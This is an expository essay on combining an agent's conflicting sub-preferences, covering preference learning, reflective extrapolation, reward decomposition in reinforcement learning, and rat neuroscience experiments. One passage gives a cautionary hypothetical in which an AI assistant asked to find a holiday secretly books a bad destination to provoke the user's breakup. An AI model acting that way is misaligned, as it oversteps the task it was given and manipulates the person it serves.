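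David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks a person's desires determine her good should improve those desires at all. We check a watch's batteries because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch, but if the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to check. Sobel answers that information makes a person's desire respond to what the option would really be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it and still benefit from eating it. This is a good reason to correct beliefs, but not to favour A over B when both understand their options perfectly.

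### Armstrong's sorting robot

Armstrong has designed a procedure that turns conflicting preferences into a single utility function. As with his radio robot, meta-preferences help determine which aims count. *Full toy model for preference learning* demonstrates the procedure on an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. Sloppy training has given the robot a jumble of preferences about where these objects should go.

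The procedure starts with short hypothetical questions in which only one thing changes, such as whether a cube is better in the cube bin or on the floor. The robot answers several wordings of each question, and its answers can vary in strength. Their average strength becomes the weight of a "partial preference". A learning program groups equivalent questions and ignores trivial preferences, such as a very slight one for one floor tile over another.

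| Partial preference | Cubes | Eggs | Cubes, adjusted | Eggs, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting value of the right bin | 10.46 | 8.60 | 9.84 | 9.22 |

The unadjusted weights for cubes are inconsistent. If the right bin is 12 better than the floor, and the floor is 12 better than the wrong bin, the right bin should be 24 better than the wrong one, but the weight for that comparison is 20. Armstrong looks for the utilities that fit the weights best, with v for the right bin, 0 for the floor and −v for the wrong bin. We can reproduce his numbers by squaring the difference between each weight and the corresponding gap in utility, multiplying the square by the weight, and minimizing the total. For cubes,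 the total is 20(2v − 20)² + 12(v − 12)² + 12(v − 12)², which is smallest when v is about 10.46.

Two meta-preferences then adjust the weights. One, with a weight of 1, favours treating cubes and eggs alike, so it moves the weight of each preference about the bins by 1 towards that of its counterpart. The other, with a weight of 2, favours counting only preferences that involve bins, so it reduces the weight for keeping cubes off the belt from 2 to 0 and removes a separate preference, with a weight of 1, against letting objects move along the belt. Refitting the utilities gives the last two columns of the table.

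At several points, the designer has to make a choice that the robot's preferences don't settle. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor, but it dislikes eggs moving along the belt. Armstrong's default is to give belt situations and floor situations the same average value. An egg that has just arrived on the belt then counts as better than an egg on the floor, which he admits conflicts with common sense. When purple cubes arrive later, the robot could ignore them, treat them as partly red, or sort them into their own bin. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how the learning program extends its concepts, on the designer's defaults, or on the robot's meta-preferences.

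The designer also has to choose how to combine the weights. Suppose we record the preferences of A and B separately, using the differences between their values for X, Y and Z as weights, and apply the same formula. With Y set at 0, X and Z both score −1, so Y ranks highest. If we double B's numbers, X scores −6 and Z scores 4, so Z ranks highest. The scale problem remains. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that people find it hard to use a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not notice when they fail.

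The robot might have a preference about the procedure itself, such as reducing each weight by the standard deviation of the answers behind it, which Armstrong suggests to penalise uncertainty. He combines the result with the standard procedure's result, and the designer decides how much the standard procedure counts.

If A and B took turns answering, this penalty would remove everything they disagree about, even if the designer meant only to remove noise. A would favour X over Y by 4, and B would favour Y over X by 5. The average favours Y by 0.5, but the standard deviation is 4.5, so the preference disappears. The same happens to every other comparison among X, Y and Z. The preference for Y over the deadlock N survives, because A favours Y by 6 and B by 5, and subtracting the standard deviation of 0.5 from the average of 5.5 leaves 5.

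### Where reflection ends up

Kulveit and Hadshar object that the conflict recurs among meta-preferences. They think people probably have many fixed points, perhaps infinitely many, where a fixed point is a combination of preferences and meta-preferences that further reflection would leave unchanged.

Suppose A and B each want the other to count for less, and each round of reflection moves up to ten percentage points of weight to whichever part already has more. One agent starts with 52 per cent of the weight on A, and another starts with 48 per cent. Both pick Y at first, on the original scales. After one round, A has 62 per cent in the first agent and 38 per cent in the second, so the first picks X and the second picks Z. A few rounds later, A has all the weight in the first agent, B has all the weight in the second, and the weights stop changing. An agent that started with exactly equal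 weights would keep picking Y, but even a tiny change in those weights would lead it towards giving one part all the weight.

The parts may also develop at different rates. Many proposals for extrapolation give each part more computing power and let the parts work out a new bargain. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that some values are harder to compute than others. Judging whether a plan will help one's friends flourish takes much more computation than judging whether it will increase one's bank balance. It isn't clear whether the parts would keep their relative influence, or whether they should. The problem is worse under Critch's theorem, which implies that weight shifts towards parts that predict well. If each part has to divide limited computing power between working out its values and predicting the world, parts with simple values can use more of it for prediction and will tend to gain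 influence.

The order of reflection and reconciliation then matters. In *CEV*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, one participant argues that people's wishes become harder to reconcile the further we extrapolate them, and suggests reconciling them first. If A and B agree on equal weights and the original scales before they reflect, and keep to that agreement, they will choose Y. If they reflect first and B's numbers double, they will choose Z under equal weights.

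Kulveit and Hadshar give an example of how extrapolation could go wrong in practice. Someone asks an AI assistant to find a nice holiday destination for themselves and their partner. The assistant simulates years of the user's internal dialogue and concludes that the user stays with the partner only from fear of living alone, could overcome this fear by staying with a friend called Pete, and would prefer someone less selfish. It decides that the user would, on reflection, want to break up, so it books a horrible place that will start a fight.

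The assistant might be right about what the user would want after years of reflection, but the user hasn't done that reflection and asked only for a holiday. Part of the user presumably wants to stay, and the assistant has acted for another part without consulting either part.

Yudkowsky has a rule that would prevent this between people. A helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. An assistant that followed this rule would mention its doubts about the relationship and, if the user disagreed, still look for a nice hotel. But Yudkowsky doesn't extend the rule to very powerful systems. He thinks giving Fred a genie that warned him about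 a deadly wish and then granted it anyway would be little better than shooting him.

Kulveit and Hadshar think CEV aims at the right problem but is far from a definition a programmer could use. They also like, in principle, the idea of letting people deliberate in isolation for thousands of years. But an AI that could reliably arrange this without spoiling it would already have to be well aligned.

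Charlie Steiner, a reader who favours using meta-preferences, replied that we should expect many fixed points. There are many ways to describe a person as having preferences, so any process that is supposed to have only one possible result must be biased towards that result somewhere. He thinks plenty of the fixed points are good, and that the result will be fine if we build a reasoning process that is trustworthy by our own standards. Yudkowsky similarly expected in 2004 that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, and didn't mind as long as people ended up in a nice place to live.

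Kulveit answered that he worries less about the number of fixed points than about people setting up a process they don't understand and ending in a bad place. He would expect reasonable results from people deliberating for thousands of years, because we partly understand how people deliberate. He wouldn't trust a series of increasingly powerful GPT models that deliberated for as long and decided how to train their successors. Steiner accepted this distinction.

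Steiner's standard is easiest to meet when the parts disagree about outcomes but agree on what makes a process fair. A and B might both accept a process that kept their weights equal, even though they want different results. They would have much less reason to accept one that moved weight to whichever part was ahead, because a starting lead of four percentage points would then decide which part lost all its influence.

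## What a reward or an edit to one part does to the whole

Reflection can shift influence between an agent's parts without anyone interfering, but people also change single parts on purpose. For example, a company ties its sales bonuses to a new target, a doctor prescribes a drug that dulls hunger, or an engineer adjusts one component of a neural network. If the whole agent then behaves differently, the edited part may now want something else, but the change could also have another explanation.

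An intervention can change a part's weight, its terminal values, or its beliefs and skill. Giving the sales department a second vote on the company's board changes its weight. Replacing its staff with people who care about customers for their own sake changes its terminal values. Giving it a better forecast changes its beliefs.

A reward can change how much a part counts, what it wants, or what it knows about getting what it wants. In reinforcement learning, multiplying all of a part's rewards by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, but if the agent adds up the scores its parts give each option, that part now counts ten times as much. An extra reward for one particular outcome is closer to a value edit, because the part will now pursue that outcome. If a part already wanted food, a food pellet may only teach it which lever to press.

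### Two changes that lead to the same choice

Suppose parts A and B have equal weights on their original scales, so the whole picks Y. We could raise A's weight from 50 to 56 per cent, or leave the weights alone and edit B so that it values X at 2 instead of 0.

| | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| A's weight raised to 56% | 5.6 | 5.56 | 4.4 |
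| B's value for X raised to 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

The new weight is just above 5/9 (55.6 per cent), the threshold at which X overtakes Y. Both changes give the whole the ranking X, Y, Z, so an observer who offers it only plain choices can't tell which change happened.

B still ranks X last in both cases, though the observer might guess that it now favors X. The value edit also leaves B worse off by its new standard, because it now gets X, worth 2, instead of Y, worth 5. The compromise depended on how much B disliked X, and slightly weakening that dislike ended it.

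The whole's preferences over gambles show which of the two changes was made. After the change in weight, the whole is indifferent between Y and a gamble with a 97 per cent chance of X and a 3 per cent chance of Z, because X is barely better than Y and Z is much worse. After the value edit, Y is exactly halfway between X and Z, so the matching gamble has a 50 per cent chance of X. No change in weight could have produced that figure, because the matching chance of X falls only from 100 to 60 per cent as A's weight rises from the threshold to 100 per cent.

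But a reading of 97 per cent would not prove that the weight had changed, because raising B's value for X to about 1.03 would give the same figure. For any shift in weight towards A, some value edit would have exactly the same effect on the whole's choices. Suppose an edit replaces each of B's values with 12 per cent of A's value plus 88 per cent of B's old one, giving 1.2 for X, 5.12 for Y and 8.8 for Z. With equal weights, the whole's scores are then 5.6, 5.56 and 4.4, the same as when A has 56 per cent of the weight, so the whole would make the same choice from every menu and every set of gambles. To find the difference, an experimenter would have to silence A and test B alone. The original B is indifferent between Y and a gamble that gives X with a probability of 50 per cent and Z otherwise. For the edited B, that probability is about 48 per cent.

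### A change in beliefs that looks like a change in values

So far A and B have shared one model of the world. Suppose B alone comes to believe that an attempt to get X has a 20 per cent chance of producing Z instead. The attempt is now worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to B. The whole switches from Y to X, as it did after the value edit, and will also treat gambles as it did then. If A believed this too, the attempt would be worth only 8 to A, the whole's score for the attempt would stay at 5, and the whole would keep picking Y.

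We can tell whether the change came from B's beliefs or from an edit to its values by teaching B that X never turns into Z. The whole will return to Y if the change came from B's beliefs, but will keep its new behaviour if B's values were edited. This is the earlier test for a terminal value, applied to the whole's behaviour before and after B learns that fact.

However, a temporary change in beliefs can leave a permanent change in weight. Suppose the agent now updates its weights by Critch's rule, which multiplies each part's weight by the probability that the part gave to what actually happened. The agent tries for X and gets it. A was certain of this, so its weight stays at 0.5, while B gave it 80 per cent, so B's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A's share of the total is now exactly 5/9. If B sticks to its estimate and the same thing happens again, A's share rises to 61 per cent. If someone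 then corrected B's belief, the whole would still choose X instead of going back to Y, because B wouldn't get its lost weight back.

### The same edit under other aggregation rules

These results depend on the weighted sum. Under several other rules, raising B's value for X from 0 to 2 does not visibly change plain choices involving Y.

In a committee with vetoes, B still ranks the options Z, Y, X, so it vetoes the same swaps as before. If a coin toss gives one part full control, whichever part wins still takes its favourite. If the parts choose the option with the largest Nash product and can't use gambles, the products are now 10 × 2 = 20 for X, 6 × 5 = 30 for Y and 0 for Z, so Y still wins. The parts would choose differently only if Y were unavailable, because X and Z used to tie and X now beats Z.

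Some designers rank the parts by priority instead of adding their values. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, develop such a rule for simulated robots. They point out that with a plain sum, a low-priority part can override the others if its rewards are large enough. Under their rule, the highest-priority part rules out every action that falls too far short of its best one, and the next part chooses among those that remain. If A comes first and tolerates a loss of up to 4, it allows X and Y but not Z, and B then chooses Y. Doubling B's numbers doesn't change that choice, but doubling A's numbers puts Y 8 short of X, so A rules Y out unless someone also doubles the tolerance.

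A large enough edit changes the choice between X and Y under all these rules, but some rules need a much larger edit than others.

| Aggregation rule | X replaces Y once B values X at more than |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | 1 |
| Nash product, with N as the fallback and no gambles | 3 |
| A has priority, with a tolerance of 4 | 5 |
| Veto committee that already has Y | 5 |
| Coin toss for control, choosing from X and Y | 5 |

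Under the rules in the last three rows, the agent's behavior changes only when B's ranking of X and Y changes. Under the coin toss, the agent takes X half the time before that point and every time after it.

Gambles would again reveal the effect of the edit from 0 to 2, even to an observer who saw no change and might think the edit had failed. Before the edit, the veto committee would swap an even chance of X or Z for Y. Now B vetoes the swap, because the gamble is worth 6 to B and Y only 5. If the bargainers can use gambles, they give up Y and settle on a 62.5 per cent chance of X and a 37.5 per cent chance of Z, worth 6.25 to A and 5 to B. No weighted sum would choose Y either, whatever the weights, because some gamble between X and Z is at least as good as Y for both parts and better for one.

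A change in weight is also hard to see under some of these rules. A veto committee has no weights to change. A weighted Nash product raises each part's gain to the power of its weight, but X and Z still score 0 because each gives one part nothing. If weight means a share of control, moving A from 50 to 56 per cent makes the agent take X slightly more often from the full menu, and an observer would need roughly 300 choices to distinguish this shift from chance.

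Comparing the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour before and after an edit shows the edit's effect only if the agent's parts combine by something like a weighted sum. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. It shows that an agent with several objectives behaves as if it had one ordinary reward function only if it ranks its possible policies by a weighted sum of how well they serve each objective. An agent whose parts bargain by the Nash product generally doesn't rank policies this way. An observer could still find the reward function that fits it best, but a change in that function need not mean that any part's values have changed.

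### Learning from separate rewards

In these examples, each part knows what every option is worth to it. A part that learns from experience has only estimates, and these depend on what it expects the rest of the agent to do later.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposed a simple design for such agents. Each part has its own reward function and learns a Q-value for every available action, an estimate of the total reward the part will collect if the agent takes that action now. The parts send their Q-values to an arbiter, a program that adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. Each part then receives its own reward and revises its estimates. A simpler arbiter could use only one recommended action from each part, but then part A would recommend X, part B would recommend Z, and neither would recommend the compromise Y.

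The method for revising the estimates is crucial. Suppose the agent comes to a fork in a path. On the right, parts A and B each get a reward of 6. On the left, the path divides again, and the agent can collect either a prize worth 10 to A and nothing to B, or the reverse.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A's estimate if it expects to be in control later | 10 | 6 |
| B's estimate if it expects to be in control later | 10 | 6 |
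| Total reported to the arbiter | 20 | 12 |
| Total the parts actually get | 10 | 12 |

Each part assumes that after going left, the agent will collect that part's prize. The arbiter adds up the values of two plans that can't both happen and goes left. At the second fork, the prizes have equal totals, so the arbiter tosses a coin. Each part gets 5 on average, but would have got 6 for certain if the agent had gone right.

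The agent goes left every time, even though the right is better by A's values, by B's values and by the sum of the two. Its preference for left comes entirely from how the parts learn. An observer watching it would wrongly infer that it likes what it finds there, and editing the parts' values to remove the preference would not address the cause.

The mistake arises with Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which each part updates its estimate as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that part. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because this assumption is built into the calculation. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next. With Sarsa, if the agent tries the left path several times, A gets its prize only half the time, so its estimate falls to 5. B's estimate also falls to 5, so the total for left falls to 10 and the agent goes right.

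Russell and Zimdars show that an agent whose parts all use Sarsa reaches the best policy for the summed reward, while parts that use Q-learning can lead it to a worse one. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies the same correction to a robot that selects actions from camera images, updating the estimates for each part of the reward using the action the whole robot would take next. Each part has its own neural network, so engineers can use the separate estimates to explain why the robot preferred one action to another.

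### Agents that do nothing because every part is hopeful

The same mistake can stop an agent from acting at all. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can achieve either of its two parts' goals or wait. Achieving either goal ends the task. Suppose each goal is worth 10 to its own part, and each part counts a reward one step later as worth 90 per cent as much. Each part's estimate assumes that the agent will achieve that part's goal after waiting, so each part's value for waiting is 9. The total is 18, compared with 10 for achieving either goal, so the agent waits. The calculation is the same at every step, so the agent waits forever.

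The agent resembles Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between food and water. A coin toss would save the ass, whose options are equally good, but Laroche and colleagues point out that randomness wouldn't help their agent, because waiting appears strictly better than either goal. To an observer, the agent would seem content to stand still, although standing still gives neither part anything.

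Navigation tasks can produce similar traps. In another of their examples, three pieces of fruit lie in three directions and a wall lies in the fourth. Moving towards one piece takes the agent further from the other two. If the parts give enough weight to future rewards, walking into the wall gets the highest total, because it doesn't move the agent away from any of the fruit. Such traps can't arise if no action is ever worse for any part than losing a turn. This can hold when each part handles a separate job in a schedule, but it rarely holds when the agent has to move around.

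They also considered parts that expect the agent to act at random from then on. At our fork, this would give the correct estimate of 5 for each part, and in general it avoids the traps. But it makes the parts too cautious near danger. In a game like Pac-Man, a part that expects random steps will prefer to stay far from a ghost that the agent could easily walk around. Predicting what the arbiter will actually do, as in Sarsa, avoids both problems. It guarantees the best policy only if every part learns from the full situation. The game had about 10²⁸ possible situations, so each part had to learn from a simplified view. The method still scored well in their tests and coped with noise.

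### Rewarding or removing a part of an agent that has learned

Suppose the parts at the fork use Sarsa and have learned to go right. We then increase A's reward for its own prize from 10 to 11. The prizes on the left no longer tie, so the agent would always collect A's prize there. Once the parts have relearned their estimates, A's estimate for going left is 11 and B's is 0. The total is still below 12, so the agent keeps going right. An observer at the first fork sees no change, even though B would now get nothing if the agent went left.

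If we raise A's reward for going left to 13, the total for left is 13 and the agent goes left every time. A now gets 13 instead of 6, and B gets 0 instead of 6, although B's values, beliefs and weight haven't changed. An observer who saw only the outcomes might think someone had removed B's influence.

Silencing a part is also possible in practice. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a method that splits an agent's estimated values by type of behaviour and hides some of them when the agent chooses an action. Users can hide values during or after training. In our terms, hiding a part's estimates sets that part's weight to zero.

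But the remaining estimates may still reflect the hidden part's influence. Suppose we hide B's estimates after the agent has learned about the original fork, in which each prize was worth 10. A learned to expect 5 from the left, because B's prize won half the coin tosses, and 6 from the right. The agent therefore goes right and gets 6, although A could now get 10 by going left. An observer would conclude that A prefers the right. So if the experimenter silences the other parts of a learning agent to find out what one part wants, as proposed earlier, that part also needs time to update its estimates.

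### Why no arbiter is neutral about scale

Learning from the actual policy doesn't solve the scale problem, since the arbiter still adds up numbers that may be in different units. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated rabbit on a grid of 25 squares. One part wanted food, and it received 1 for eating and lost 0.1 on every other step. The other part wanted to avoid a wolf, and it lost 1 for meeting the wolf and received 0.1 on every other step. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf-avoiding part's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written that part.

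This change gave the wolf-avoiding part ten times its former weight, or 91 per cent of the total if the parts had counted equally before, but left that part's own preferences the same. An arbiter that added the parts' Q-values then learned to do worse on a score that counted both food and safety. An observer might infer that the rabbit had become more afraid of wolves, when someone had only changed the units of the wolf-avoiding part's Q-values.

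It would be convenient to have an arbiter that ignored such changes. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that this has a cost. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise the result, no arbiter can meet all of the following conditions when there are at least three actions:

- It can handle any set of parts.
- If every part prefers an action, the arbiter selects it.
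- How two actions compare doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Rescaling one part's numbers doesn't affect the choice.
- No part always gets its way.

The proof relies on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) gives a short version, in which a rule for combining preferences over three or more alternatives must make one person a dictator if it produces a transitive ranking, respects unanimity and ignores irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's voters report only rankings, while the parts here report numbers. But if rescaling those numbers must not affect the result, the arbiter can't use them to compare how much each part cares.

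Each aggregation rule fails at least one condition on this list. Adding the parts' values fails the condition on rescaling. Scoring each part's worst option 0 and its best 1 satisfies that condition but makes irrelevant options matter, which is how adding V made the whole switch from Y to X. If A has priority and tolerates no loss, it decides the outcome whenever it has a single favourite. A veto committee avoids the problem by often failing to choose. The condition that an agent's rule fails determines which empty changes can alter its behaviour. A change of units can alter it under a sum, and adding an option that no part wants can alter it under the 0-to-1 scale.

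Bhat and colleagues recommended a "benevolent dictator", a module that decides on behalf of the rest, but they didn't specify how it should decide. Simpkins and Isbell built one, an arbiter with its own reward function, which a programmer writes to represent the good of the whole rabbit. The arbiter learns which part to put in charge in each situation, such as the wolf-avoiding part when the wolf is near. The agent then takes that part's favourite action instead of adding up the parts' numbers. Multiplying one part's rewards by ten didn't change how well the agent did, because a part's favourite action stays the same when its rewards change scale. For the same reason, it didn't matter whether the parts learned by Sarsa or by Q-learning.

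The programmer has to decide what is good for the whole, because the parts' values don't settle it. And the arbiter can choose only among the parts' favourites. If it had to manage A and B, it could put A in charge and get X, or put B in charge and get Z, but it could not choose Y, even if its own reward function ranked Y far above X and Z.

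## Experiments in which one component was changed

A programmer working with a simulated rabbit can multiply one part's rewards by ten and know that nothing else has changed. Experimenters who work with animals or trained neural networks can alter something inside the agent and record what it then pursues, but they have to work out whether they changed a part's weight, its values or its beliefs.

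### Rats that suddenly approached a salt cue

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats to expect a disgusting taste. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water in the same way, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

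After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the salt lever without salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed.

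In many theories of learning, a cue's value depends on the rewards that have followed it. If so, the salt lever should have become attractive only gradually, after the rats had tasted salt in their new state and enjoyed it. Robinson and Berridge argue that the brain instead recalculates the cue's pull each time the animal meets it. In their model, the immediate part of this pull is the cue's learned value plus log κ, where κ depends on the animal's present state. Suppose the learned value is −3. If the state hasn't changed since training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the pull stays at −3. If κ rises to 150, its natural logarithm is about 5 and the pull becomes about +2, a change of sign that multiplying −3 by a positive number couldn't produce.

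Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that levers can be attractive. But this wouldn't explain why the lever paired with nothing stayed unattractive.

A more important limitation is that the injections changed the rat's whole body and how salt tasted. When the rats received the solution later that day, they licked their lips and paws as they would for sugar, about 40 times as often as before. That night they voluntarily drank about 21 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with about 3 normally. Salt had become good for them, so a second part with its own aims isn't needed to explain the reversal. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt appetite with a single learner that tracks how far its body is from balance. *Modeling the effects of motivation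 on choice and learning* similarly lets the value of salt depend on the animal's physiological state.

In earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge discuss, rats short of salt for the first time often failed to perform actions that would have obtained it until they had tasted salt again. An observer who watched rats approach a cue would conclude that they wanted salt, while one who watched them choose between learned actions might conclude that they didn't. The brain may have separate systems for these two tasks, but a taste of salt is enough to end the disagreement, which suggests that one system lacked information and not that their final aims differ.

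It is also unclear which component produced the change. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. Salt shortage and the cue together raised Fos by up to 1,700 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine and helps control motivation. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on salt appetite, although shutting down the region reduced the motivation for salt. The dopamine signal may therefore accompany this appetite without being necessary for it.

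### Stimulating the central amygdala

Kent Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan has also used a more precise intervention. A virus makes neurons in a rat's central amygdala produce a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser can activate them through an optical fibre. The central amygdala has a role in both fear and the pursuit of rewards. Control rats received a virus that did not make their neurons produce the protein, so the laser did not activate them.

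The laboratory first used rewards that differed only in whether the laser accompanied them. *Optogenetic Excitation of Central Amygdala Amplifies and Narrows Incentive Motivation* (Robinson, Warlow and Berridge, 2014) found that pairing the laser with a particular sugar reward made rats pursue that reward more intensely and narrowly. *Optogenetic Central Amygdala Stimulation Intensifies and Narrows Motivation for Cocaine* (Warlow, Robinson and Berridge, 2017) applied the same method to cocaine, pairing the laser with one of the holes where rats could poke their noses to get the drug.

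In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) let rats choose between sugar and cocaine. Five rats received laser stimulation with sugar and six with cocaine. By the fourth day, both groups chose the reward paired with the laser 87 per cent of the time, whereas five control rats chose it about half the time. The experimenters could therefore decide which reward a rat would usually pursue.

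Laser stimulation could even make rats pursue something painful. Other rats encountered a metal rod that gave electric shocks, and the laser came on whenever they moved within two centimetres of it. The six control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away, often kicking bedding over it. The sixteen stimulated rats kept returning, and received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They also chewed the rod, climbed over a barrier to reach it, and poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound they had heard near it.

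In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the experiment and compared types of neuron. Stimulating only the neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor worked about as well as stimulating all types together. The table gives the average number of shocks per session, which the researchers capped at 20.

| Neurons stimulated | Days 1–3, laser on | Day 4, laser off | Day 5, laser on |
|---|---|---|---|
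| All types | 13.9 | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| D1 neurons only | 14.5 | 2.1 | 11.5 |

Control rats averaged 1.75 shocks on the first three days. Stimulating neurons that release the stress-related chemical CRF didn't attract rats to the rod. However, *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems* reports that stimulating such neurons made rats prefer one of two equal cocaine options by 4 to 1.

The rats may have accepted a few of the shocks because they wanted the laser rather than the rod, but wanting the laser can't easily explain the rest. When Nguyen and Berridge let rats earn the laser alone, a majority of those stimulated in all neuron types or in D1 neurons worked for it. But the rats that never worked for it had still received an average of about 14 shocks a session, compared with about 17 for those that did. Any rat could also have had the laser without a shock by staying close to the rod without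 touching it, and none did.

Stimulation doesn't seem to have dulled the pain, because the rats still flinched at each shock and began to avoid the rod as soon as the laser was off. The laser also didn't simply trigger chewing, because stimulated rats didn't chew a wooden block more than usual.

### Why a simple bonus doesn't explain the results

Another laboratory found clearer limits. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus*, Fraser, Kim and colleagues (2024) stimulated the central amygdala whenever a rat licked one of two bottles. If both bottles held the same drink, rats drank more from the bottle paired with stimulation. Stimulation also made them drink more maltodextrin, a mildly sweet carbohydrate, than sugar, which they normally prefer. But it didn't reliably increase how much alcohol they drank when the alternative was sugar.

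Stimulation could produce this pattern by adding a fixed amount to the value of whatever it accompanies. Suppose it adds 3, and a rat values sugar at 10, maltodextrin at 8 and alcohol at 4. Maltodextrin rises to 11 and beats sugar, but alcohol rises only to 7. The Michigan rats' strong preference for cocaine doesn't contradict this account, since cocaine may have been closer in value to sugar. Fraser and colleagues also point out that their rats had to drink the alcohol, while the cocaine went directly into a vein, and that the cocaine experiments used longer bursts of laser light.

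The shock rod is harder to explain this way. If the rod is worth −5, a bonus of 6 makes it slightly attractive, but the same bonus should make a harmless rod very attractive. When Nguyen and Berridge tested a rod that triggered the laser without giving shocks, stimulated rats touched it about 18 to 20 times, no more than they did without the laser, while controls touched it about 26 times. Changing the weight doesn't explain the results either, because multiplying −5 by any positive number leaves it negative.

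Warlow and colleagues suggest that stimulation makes an object attractive only if the object already provokes a strong reaction, pleasant or unpleasant. But a strong reaction isn't enough. When they paired the laser with a tone that signalled an unavoidable shock, the rats froze more at the tone, as if they feared it more. These shocks were stronger than the rod's and didn't come from an object that the rats could approach or avoid. The researchers don't know which of these differences made stimulation increase fear rather than attraction.

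### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge and his colleagues explain their results by distinguishing "wanting" from "liking". "Wanting", also called incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts at a given moment. "Liking" is the pleasure of receiving the reward. In rats, researchers measure "liking" partly by facial reactions. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws at a sweet taste, but gapes and shakes its head at a bitter one. Both "wanting" and "liking" differ from ordinary wanting, in which a person judges that something would be good and plans to get it.

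"Wanting" and "liking" often go together, but an intervention can change one without the other. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review, describes experiments in which raising dopamine made rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, while changes to dopamine signalling didn't reliably affect "liking". Warlow and colleagues cite an earlier study in which stimulating the central amygdala increased the pursuit of sugar but not the facial reactions to it. Fraser and colleagues similarly found that stimulation mostly increased how often rats began to drink, rather than how many licks they took each time, a common measure of how good a drink tastes.

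This is why pursuit alone can mislead an observer. In both the salt and shock-rod experiments, rats approached and nibbled a metal object they would normally have avoided. The salt-deprived rats also enjoyed salt when they tasted it, so someone who wanted to help them should have given them some. The rats in the shock-rod experiment showed no sign of enjoying the shocks, and giving them the rod would have harmed them.

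Berridge and Aldridge connect "wanting" to a distinction between four kinds of utility. Decision utility is the value of an outcome as inferred from an agent's choice. Experienced utility is how good the outcome feels when it comes, predicted utility is how good the agent expects it to feel, and remembered utility is how good it seems afterwards. With the laser on, the rod had high decision utility. The rats' flinching suggests its experienced utility was low, and their retreat when the laser was off suggests they remembered it as bad.

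An inverse reinforcement learning program that assumes noisy rationality would infer only decision utility. Given a record of rats returning to the rod, it would assign the rod a positive reward. If the program also had data from the day without the laser, it might add a second goal of avoiding the rod and model the rats as switching between the two goals. This model would predict their movements well, but it would be wrong to conclude that the rats had two parts with opposite preferences about electric shocks.

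### Sub-agents or components of one agent?

The stimulated rats found new means when the usual ones were blocked, so they passed one of the earlier tests for a part with its own aim. In the 2025 experiment, they crossed the barrier and touched the rod about ten to twelve times a session, compared with about once for controls. The controls also crossed the barrier about six times a session without touching the rod, so they were willing to climb.

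But the ability to plan a route belongs to the whole rat, and the stimulated neurons don't seem to have a fixed aim. Depending on what it was paired with, the same kind of stimulation made rats favour sugar, cocaine or the rod, or made them more fearful. A part that wanted sugar for its own sake wouldn't help the rat pursue cocaine instead. The central amygdala seems more likely to help determine how strongly the rat reacts to whatever is in front of it.

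Silencing the region gives similar evidence. Fraser and colleagues used a different light-sensitive protein to inhibit these neurons while rats drank from one of two bottles. The rats drank less from that bottle when both bottles held the same sugar or alcohol solution, but inhibition never reversed a choice between different drinks. If parts A and B of our divided agent were compromising on Y, silencing either would change the choice.

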